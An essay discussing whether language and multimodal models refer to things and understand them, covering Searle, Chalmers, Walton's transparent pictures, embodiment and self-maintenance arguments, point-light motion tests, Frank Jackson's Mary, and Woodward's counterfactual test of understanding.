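Suppose the text reads "Nobody watered it for a week, and now the rose is", the next word is "wilting", and the model gives "wilting" a probability of 0.5, "blooming" 0.3 and "red" 0.2. The adjustments are then +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. One example therefore changes how well all the candidates fit the context, and many examples together separate the flower from the verb in "prices rose". In a network of limited size, the profiles have to share parameters, so no single number represents roses. Rhee suggests that many of a model's false statements come from following the wrong profile.

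The equation is correct, but it also applies to random strings that nobody ever used to refer to anything. Any reference must come from the text's history, as Rhee acknowledges when he writes that mathematics doesn't create reference from nothing. His account adds a description of how a model might use this inherited reference. He claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, and he denies that they understand or refer as people do.

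### What a photograph adds

Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument suggested that a computer could understand words if it were put inside a robot with a television camera. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that he, sitting inside, wouldn't know which ones came from it. The projector in a vision-language model likewise turns a picture into the same kind of input as words. On this view, pixels are another code, and adding them doesn't give the model's symbols meaning.

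Chalmers points out that a program could write out an image file as text and give it to a powerful language model, which might process it about as well as a multimodal model processes the image. He asks why such a small difference in format should decide whether a system has sensory concepts or experiences. Perhaps neither model has them, perhaps both do, or perhaps only the multimodal model does, because images play a different enough role in it. Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards the view that both could have them. He also notes that GPT-4 did about equally well on standard exams with and without image training, although written exams are a poor test of the benefits of sight.

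The opposing view starts from how photographs come about. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a photograph depends on its subject in a way that doesn't pass through the photographer's beliefs. If a gardener mistakenly thinks that her rose is wilting, her description will say so, but her photograph will show a healthy flower. The two routes to a model's answer are:

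- description: flower → what the gardener believes → sentence → answer
- photograph: flower → light → camera → pixels → answer

Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people choose what to photograph, so human choices shape the images a model receives, as they do its text. But they add that a picture may give more direct access to properties such as shape, because it resembles its subject much more than a sentence does.

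These views answer different questions, and both can be right. A file of pixel values is a code, and writing it out as text changes nothing important about it. The text still depends on the flower because it contains all the camera's numbers. A photograph's origin, rather than its format, ties it to its subject. An image generator could produce exactly the same pixels without any flower. This partly answers Chalmers's puzzle, since the format makes no difference to what the file is about, but whether the format matters to experience remains open.

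A model also has to learn to connect pixels with words. Bender and Koller considered a system given large, unlinked collections of text and photographs, and argued that it could not answer when asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. If picture networks and text networks organised the world in closely similar ways, a learner might in principle match the two by structure alone, but the similarity found so far is too coarse for that. In practice, developers supply pictures paired with words.

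Training on pairs of images and captions may still not be enough to make a model's states refer to the world, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière. CLIP's states had to help match pictures with captions, but that task didn't clearly require them to represent flowers instead of patterns in pixels. They also hold that a vision-language model built around an existing language model inherits whatever reference the language model had, and gains none from the added connection to an image encoder. This claim about the connection seems too hasty, because developers often train it on questions about pictures that have correct answers. If rewarding accurate answers can give a text model's states the function of representing the world, it should do the same for states that carry information from a photograph.

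### A wilting rose

Suppose a woman photographs a rose on her windowsill and uploads the picture to a vision-language model, which writes, "The rose in this photo is wilting."

| Account | What "the rose" refers to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Her rose, but only as she reads the sentence | The program follows rules about shapes, and pixels are more shapes |
| Harnad | Her rose, if the image encoder counts as a sense | Basic words need a link to categories learned through the senses |
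| Bender and Koller | Possibly her rose | Their argument rules out only systems trained on form alone |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The words can have meaning whatever they refer to | "Wilting" has a role connected with water, age and dying |
| Chalmers | Her rose, if the model can think | The model can borrow "rose" from other speakers and describe the flower by way of the photo |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Her rose, if training selected the relevant states for accuracy | Reference needs both information and a function |
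| Rhee | Her rose, in a derivative sense | The context selects a profile that the model inherited from human language |

Most of these accounts let the word "rose" refer to roses in general. The phrase "the rose in this photo" is harder to explain, because it has to pick out one flower that no training text mentioned. Suppose two neighbours photograph ailing roses that look the same, and happen to get identical files. The model performs the same calculation for both and gives them the same sentence. On a causal account, it has referred to a different flower in each conversation. An account based only on conceptual role can't distinguish the two cases, since nothing inside the model differs. The causal answer is more natural here, because one rose might recover overnight and the other might not.

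However, a model can use other people's words to refer to an object even if no state in the model carries information about that object. Suppose the model writes "wilting" about every rose, and would have written it even if the upload had failed. Its phrase "the rose in this photo" would still refer to the flower on the windowsill, just as a person with her eyes shut can refer to "the rose in front of me". To find out whether the model represents this rose, an experimenter has to replace the photograph with one of a fresh rose and see whether the answer changes.

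Even then, the answer may depend on something other than wilting. If the model also answers "wilting" for a healthy rose in brownish evening light, it has either misjudged the flower or correctly detected a brownish picture. Causal theories have long faced this difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes as the problem of separating the causes that fix what a state means from causes that merely happen to produce it. Here the flower, the evening light and the camera's settings all helped produce the answer.

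Coelho Mollo and Millière would look at what training selected the state for. If developers rewarded agreement with captions, the caption writers had usually seen only the photographs, and the same light might have misled them. If the reward depended on checking the plants themselves, calling the healthy rose "wilting" would have counted as an error, and training would have kept the state only if it tracked the flower's condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about assigning one exact content to every state. Whether the state tracks the rose's condition or its appearance hardly matters in daylight, but it does matter in the evening, when the woman is deciding whether to throw the rose away.

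## Arguments that understanding needs a body

Even if the model is right about the woman's rose, and its words refer to the flower on her windowsill, some people will say that it doesn't understand wilting because it has never needed water. This objection can rest on three separate claims. The first is that people build their concepts out of sensing and acting, so a system that has done neither lacks those concepts. The second is that things matter only to a system that has to keep itself alive. The third is that some knowledge consists in having had an experience, so no description can replace it. Writers often treat these as one claim, but a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

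### Concepts built from sensing and acting

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that thinking about something partly re-enacts the brain activity of perceiving it or acting on it. Someone who reads "she grasped the cup" briefly reactivates some of what happens in her own brain when she picks one up. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes this hypothesis as "embodied simulation" and includes emotional states as well as sensory and motor ones. To conclude that a model lacks the concept of grasping, the argument needs three premises:

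1. When people understand "grasp", sensory and motor states become active.
2. Those states are part of the concept, not a side effect of having understood the word.
3. Nothing else could do the same work.

Brain research supports the premise about activity. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that words such as "grasp" and "run" engage circuits tied to the actions they name. But this activity could be a side effect of understanding, just as a person's mouth may water at the word "lemon" only because she has already understood it. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the activity and see whether comprehension suffers, as they do with networks. The experiment in which people recalled "to take a guitar" less well with their hands behind their backs is a step in this direction, but it tested memory, and presumably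 everyone still understood the phrase.

The weakest premise is that only bodily experience can provide understanding. People blind from birth use "peek" and "sparkle" correctly, so understanding these words doesn't require sight. A defender can answer that blind people still have other senses and a moving body, and that models differ most from people on words for movement.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training on pictures helps models understand perceptual concepts, as it should if concepts come from perception. The study tested 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception. One task compared the models' vectors for words, and the other asked questions. Vision-language models did no better than text-only models on either task. This may mean that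 captioned pictures are a poor substitute for seeing. But the models did significantly worse on sight than on the other senses. If the lack of a body were the main obstacle, questions about interoception, such as hunger or heartbeat, should have been the hardest. The comparison is rough, since the questions about sight may have been more difficult, and the models had particular trouble with spatial reasoning.

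In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made a more radical claim, now known as enactivism, that an animal and its world take shape together through what the animal does. They used the kittens on the carousel as an example. They denied that the mind works mainly by building an inner picture of a world that is already there.

A fielder can catch a high ball without working out its landing point from its speed and angle. If she keeps adjusting her running so that the ball seems to move in a straight line across her view, she will arrive where it comes down. By running this way, she avoids some of the prediction that would otherwise require a world model.

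The best reply is that this works only while a ball is in the air and she is free to run. She can't use it to work out where yesterday's ball would have landed in a stronger wind. For that, she needs some internal state that stands in for the absent ball, and the example doesn't show that a network couldn't have one too.

The argument from sensing and acting therefore applies mainly to competence, where it predicts failures that experimenters can look for. It applies to grasping why things are so only if the re-enacted states turn out to be part of the concepts people use in explanations. It doesn't apply to felt comprehension, because sensory and motor states can be active without anyone feeling anything.

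### Things that matter to a living system

Broken glass on the floor is bad for a barefoot child. A text model can describe the danger in detail, but the glass can't do it any harm. The argument from self-maintenance starts from this difference:

1. Part of understanding broken glass is grasping that it is bad to step on.
2. Nothing is good or bad for a system unless the system itself can do well or badly.
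3. Only a system that must work to stay in existence can do well or badly.
4. A generative model stays in existence whatever it outputs.

The biologist Humberto Maturana, working with Varela, described living things as systems that continually produce their own parts, and regarded living as a process of cognition. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio ties reasoning to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps bodily conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. *Shared worlds, shared minds* applies a similar idea to learning, and argues that organisms find out what matters to them through interoception, the sensing of their internal states. Interoception would then be more than another type of data, because a room at 10°C or 30°C need not harm the person in it, while blood at either temperature would harm her.

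Engineers can imitate this regulation. Let *h* be an internal variable, such as a robot's battery charge, and h* its target. The robot's reward for an action is the amount by which the action brings *h* closer to the target:

reward = |h* − h before| − |h* − h after|

If a robot's target battery charge is 80%, it gets a reward of 30 for going from 40% to 70% at a charging point and loses 10 for dropping from 40% to 30% while climbing a ramp. If it learns from these rewards, it will come to seek chargers and avoid ramps.

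Evolution set the targets for human blood sugar, and hunger still matters to people. So a critic can't conclude that the number matters no more to the robot than the score matters to a chess program just because an engineer chose the target. The consequences of failure are a better reason to distinguish robots from animals. An animal dies if its temperature leaves the safe range, while a program can keep running after its simulated energy reaches zero.

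The premise that only self-maintaining systems can do well or badly has the least support. People care about things that have nothing to do with their survival, such as whether a proof is correct or what happens to strangers after their own death. Such concerns may have grown out of the need to survive, but that wouldn't show that only something with that need could have them.

A text model can warn the child perfectly well without a body, so this argument doesn't establish that competence requires one. But if Damasio is right that feelings arise from the regulation of a living body, felt comprehension does require one, and a model with nothing to regulate would lack it, however accurate its warnings.

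### A proposal for internal embodiment

Kadambi and colleagues, including Damasio, use both arguments and distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment means interacting with the surroundings, which robots already do to some degree. Internal embodiment means continuously modelling one's own internal state. They report that nobody has yet built this, in the biological sense, into a multimodal language model.

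In their example, a dinner guest asks where the salt is. The person being asked knows where her own hand is, how to hold a salt shaker, and that the question is really a request. They argue that an AI model without internal and external models of this kind only labels and classifies.

As an illustration, they showed models a point-light display, a figure made only of dots at the main joints of a human body. One version of Gemini 2.0 labeled the dots a constellation. Two later or larger versions did much better, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees disrupted recognition in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used only one picture and a rotated copy, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

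Four of the same researchers ran a larger test, reported in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025). They made 228 moving displays from recordings of real actions, such as dancing or washing windows, and asked models to choose the right description from three. On the 158 displays with one figure, the models averaged 37.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Guessing on 158 items would produce a score between about 26% and 41% in 95% of cases, and only three of the 12 reported scores were above that range. Both of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on these displays were below 33.3%, although the researchers state that every model beat chance. Only two people took the test, and they scored about 93%.

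The models received only eight consecutive small frames, which would cover about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, and Gemini got its eight as a single grid. Sweeping and mopping look much alike over so short a time. Models also have difficulty producing such figures. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), more than 90% of the 53 models tested could not produce even a basic human figure out of dots.

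These failures show a lack of competence, but they are weak evidence that the lack of a body causes it. The newer Gemini models recognised the upright figure, and they have no body either. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, yet it also mentions that newborns recognise the display, and newborns have never walked. They might inherit a sensitivity to bodies or acquire one in the womb. To test the explanation, researchers could train one copy of a network on recordings of human joints and another on controlling a simulated body with the same joints. If the second copy recognised new displays better after equal amounts of data, controlling a body would have taught it something that watching didn't.

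Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models internal variables, such as energy, heat stress and arousal, that change over time and affect what the model finds rewarding. They would test such a system in three ways:

- The model must keep its variables stable by resting or finding food, even when this interferes with a task.
- Several models share an environment in which one's internal state affects another's, and the experimenter checks whether they help each other.
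- The model must monitor its own states instead of only criticising its earlier output.

The second idea builds on work with simpler learning agents, which helped one another only when the experimenters linked their internal states.

In *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports that the journal *Neuron* published a version of the paper on 1 April 2026 and that the researchers don't think AI has to copy human biology. UCLA Health lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence as signals that a model might track. These are much easier to supply than hunger, but they also change the argument, because a model could monitor its own uncertainty without a body or any risk to its existence. Ordinary language models already show some evidence of internal monitoring, such as Claude's occasional detection of injected concepts. A model with a reliable sense of its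 own uncertainty would be more competent, but the argument from self-maintenance would apply to it just as much.

### An agent that lives on the internet

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a body is one way to get what intelligence needs, but not the only way. (Shrikanth Narayanan is not the Srini Narayanan who worked on the embodiment paper.) They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and hold that intelligence needs grounding instead. They treat a system as intelligent if it has four properties, and claim that none of these requires a body:

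| Property | What it requires, according to Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Grounding, because patterns among symbols do not make one state better than another |
| Prediction | Neither grounding nor a body, as language models show |
| Grasp of causes | Acting in an environment with consistent rules, which can be digital |
| Learning from experience | Grounded feedback and a way to improve, as in programs that mastered Go |

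They reply to Damasio that survival is just a very hard, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment. Animals needed intelligence to achieve it, but an equally hard goal in a rich enough digital environment would require it too. For example, they describe a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools, keeps notes in files, and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, compare the returns from different jobs, and do more of whatever pays best.

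This is a strong reply to the view that intelligent behaviour requires a body, but a weaker one to the claim about what matters to a system. Ma and Narayanan treat feelings, consciousness and the ability to form new goals as human properties that intelligence doesn't need, so a person gives the agent its goals. The same person transfers money and gets past checks for bots on the agent's instructions, so the agent relies on a human body for these tasks. Ma and Narayanan also assume that the agent gets computing power and energy for free, so it loses nothing if it earns no money.

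An agent that had to pay for its own server, and that stopped running when the money ran out, would have to work to stay in existence. It would meet the main condition of the self-maintenance argument without a biological or robotic body. Someone who still denied that anything mattered to it would need another reason, perhaps that the agent feels nothing or that it doesn't make its own parts as a cell does.

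Ma and Narayanan concede that a system without a body might lack physical intuition, but they deny that intelligence requires such intuition. An agent that has never lifted anything might therefore count as intelligent but understand glasses less well than a child does. They also expect that AI will probably first reach intelligence through a body, because consistent, detailed digital environments are hard to build.

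### Joining pictures, words and actions

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be able to solve physical problems such as untying a knot or repairing a car, and that adding more types of data to a model won't achieve this. A network trained on lists of Othello moves can recover the board because people can play the whole game with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way.

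Spiegel suspects that language models rely on rules about words. A model could learn that "the apple is in the fridge" is acceptable and "the fridge is in the apple" is not by putting the two nouns in special grammatical categories, without representing their sizes. This is possible for a few nouns, but for 10,000 things, a table of what fits inside what has nearly 100 million entries, while a list of sizes has 10,000. A network with a limited number of parameters may therefore learn to represent something like size.

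His objection to joining data types is more specific. Many different captions fit one picture, and many different movements carry out one instruction, so the vectors that connect a model's separately trained parts can't hold everything that matters. The part of the network that turns a vector into words or pixels has to fill in the rest, so the vector's meaning may differ between the part that writes and the part that draws. This could explain why ChatGPT proposed a liner for the leaking cup and then drew the cup without one.

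Spiegel recommends one perceptual system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Networks that train on text and images together from the start partly follow this design, but they still learn from recordings. He also complains that models copy concepts people have already formed, when a general intelligence should form new ones by interacting with the world itself.

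The evidence from robots only partly supports Spiegel, since V-JEPA 2 needed very few recorded actions after training on a great deal of video. His argument applies to competence at physical tasks. It doesn't show that a model that fails at those tasks understands nothing about them, since a football commentator can understand the game without being able to play it.

### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson introduced Mary in 1982. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued:

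1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts about seeing red.
2. When she sees red, she learns something new.
3. The physical facts are therefore not all the facts.

Jackson wanted to show that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false, and later gave up that conclusion. The claim about understanding needs only the argument's second step, that Mary learns something by seeing red that she couldn't have learned from any description. If she does, a system that has only descriptions also lacks what she learned.

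Philosophers disagree about what Mary learns when she first sees red. Daniel Dennett denied that she learns anything, because someone who really knew all the physical facts could work out in advance how red would affect her. Others say that she already knew the fact but now has a new way of thinking about it. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains no new information, only the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red.

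If Mary gains only abilities when she first sees red, a multimodal model that picks out red roses in photographs and draws new ones on request has at least some version of what she gains. On Jackson's original view, the model gains nothing like it unless processing a red picture feels like something to it, and no agreed test can settle whether it does. Mary is also closer to us than to a text model, since she has normal eyes and has seen black, white and grey all her life.

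Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, discuss a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The girl can define the word, but she hasn't had the experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a cause of understanding and not a part of it. Falling in love might be the only way for a person to form a good internal model of love, while the understanding is having the model. If so, the experience isn't strictly necessary, because a network could get the same model by copying another network's parameters.

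The case of Mary bears most directly on felt comprehension. It does little to show that she lacks competence, since she can predict better than anyone which lights people will call red. She also grasps why they do so, down to the cells in the eye. If she lacks understanding, it is of what people experience when they see red.

### Whether a world model is enough

Some people who reject all three arguments conclude that a system with a good enough world model understands the world. To test this claim, we need some idea of what understanding adds to correct prediction. The philosopher James Woodward bases understanding on the ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?"

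Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of observations. The other uses the standard formula to calculate it from the time and the strength of gravity, *g*.

In their example the table gets 83% of the test questions right and the formula only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who measures understanding by test scores will prefer the table, but the formula does better on Woodward's question because it can be applied to the Moon, for which the table has no entry. There *g* is about 1.6 m/s² instead of 9.8, so the formula gives a fall of 3.2 m in two seconds instead of 19.6 m.

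A world model should do well on this test, because an experimenter can change the state or the action and see what the model's rule for how states change predicts. This applies even to the domino computer, which Gupta and Pruthi use to distinguish world models from understanding. If somebody enters 642 instead of 641, a model that tracks every domino will correctly predict that the domino that stayed up for 641 will now fall. For 643, it will predict that the domino stays up again.

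The difference appears with broader questions, such as which numbers leave the domino standing. The model can only answer this by running one number after another. To predict what would happen if someone built the same machine out of water pipes, it has to start again with a model of water. A person who knows that the machine tests for primes can answer both questions immediately. Understanding in Woodward's sense therefore comes in degrees, and a world model has it for changes to the things its states describe. A model that also represented and used primality would have more of this understanding.

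Mathematical proofs are a harder case. In 1990 Don Zagier gave a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 4 + 9. Mathematicians can check the proof easily, but many struggle to understand it, according to Gupta and Pruthi. Gupta and Pruthi borrow a list of abilities relevant to understanding a proof from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad. The list includes picking out the key step, explaining why a step is natural and giving an overview.

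Woodward's question works here too. For a prime *p*, Zagier's proof rearranges a finite set of number triples, and it depends on exactly one triple staying in place:

(1, 1, (p − 1) / 4)

For 13 this is (1, 1, 3). For 7 it would be (1, 1, 1.5), which isn't in the set because the proof uses only whole numbers. Someone who only checks the steps will notice that this one fails for 7, but someone who understands the proof can also say that a cleverer rearrangement wouldn't help. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so two squares can never add up to a number like 7, which leaves 3.

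Gupta and Pruthi's last case is Niels Bohr's atomic theory of 1913. In Bohr's model, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, and when it jumps to a lower one the atom gives off light with the frequency:

f = (E_outer − E_inner) / h

Here the two values of E are the energies of the orbits and *h* is Planck's constant. A world model with this rule could predict hydrogen's red line from a jump between the third and second orbits, and its blue-green line from a jump between the fourth and second. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that predicting the lines isn't enough to understand the theory. One also has to know the problem Bohr was trying to solve, which was that atoms emit light in sharp lines instead of a continuous spread. If atoms emitted a continuous spread, he would have had no reason to restrict the orbits.

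Understanding a theory is different from understanding an atom, so the case is less damaging than it looks. A chemist may know very well how hydrogen behaves without knowing why Bohr proposed his orbits. She doesn't understand a piece of scientific reasoning, but a world model of hydrogen was never meant to include that reasoning.

Many present systems fail Woodward's test before these finer questions arise. One model gave nearly perfect directions in New York, but asking it what to do if a few streets were closed exposed its inconsistent map of the city. A better world model would make a system more competent and, if the model's states included the right ideas, better able to grasp why things happen. Woodward's test doesn't require the system to feel anything.

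### Different and lesser understanding

A model that understands differently from people doesn't necessarily understand less. Woodward's test suggests one standard for comparison, by which one system understands something less well than another if the second can answer every what-if question the first can, and more. By this standard, the domino tracker understands the prime-testing machine less well than a person who can follow the dominoes and also knows about primes.

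A child and a text model often can't be ranked by how much they understand. The model can describe how a glass would break if the manufacturer had cooled it too quickly, and the child can show with her hands how much harder she would have to grip it if it were wet. Each can answer questions the other can't, though more training might change that for either. The same is true of Mary and an ordinary painter, or of a blind biologist and a sighted birdwatcher.

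Some differences in understanding can't be measured by counting the questions someone can't answer. Chen and colleagues give the example that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, which many people know but can't imagine. A picture of a bowling ball beside a peppercorn makes it vivid. The picture adds no information, since anyone can take the cube root and find that the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the viewer now understands the same thing more deeply or has gained another kind of understanding, perhaps one that a system without consciousness could never have.

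Whether its absence matters depends on what someone wants from a person or model that understands. An astronomer planning a mission does not need the bowling ball. A woman whose father has just died may prefer to talk to a friend who has lost a parent, because the friend knows what it is like, even if a model's predictions about grief would be more accurate and its replies better worded.
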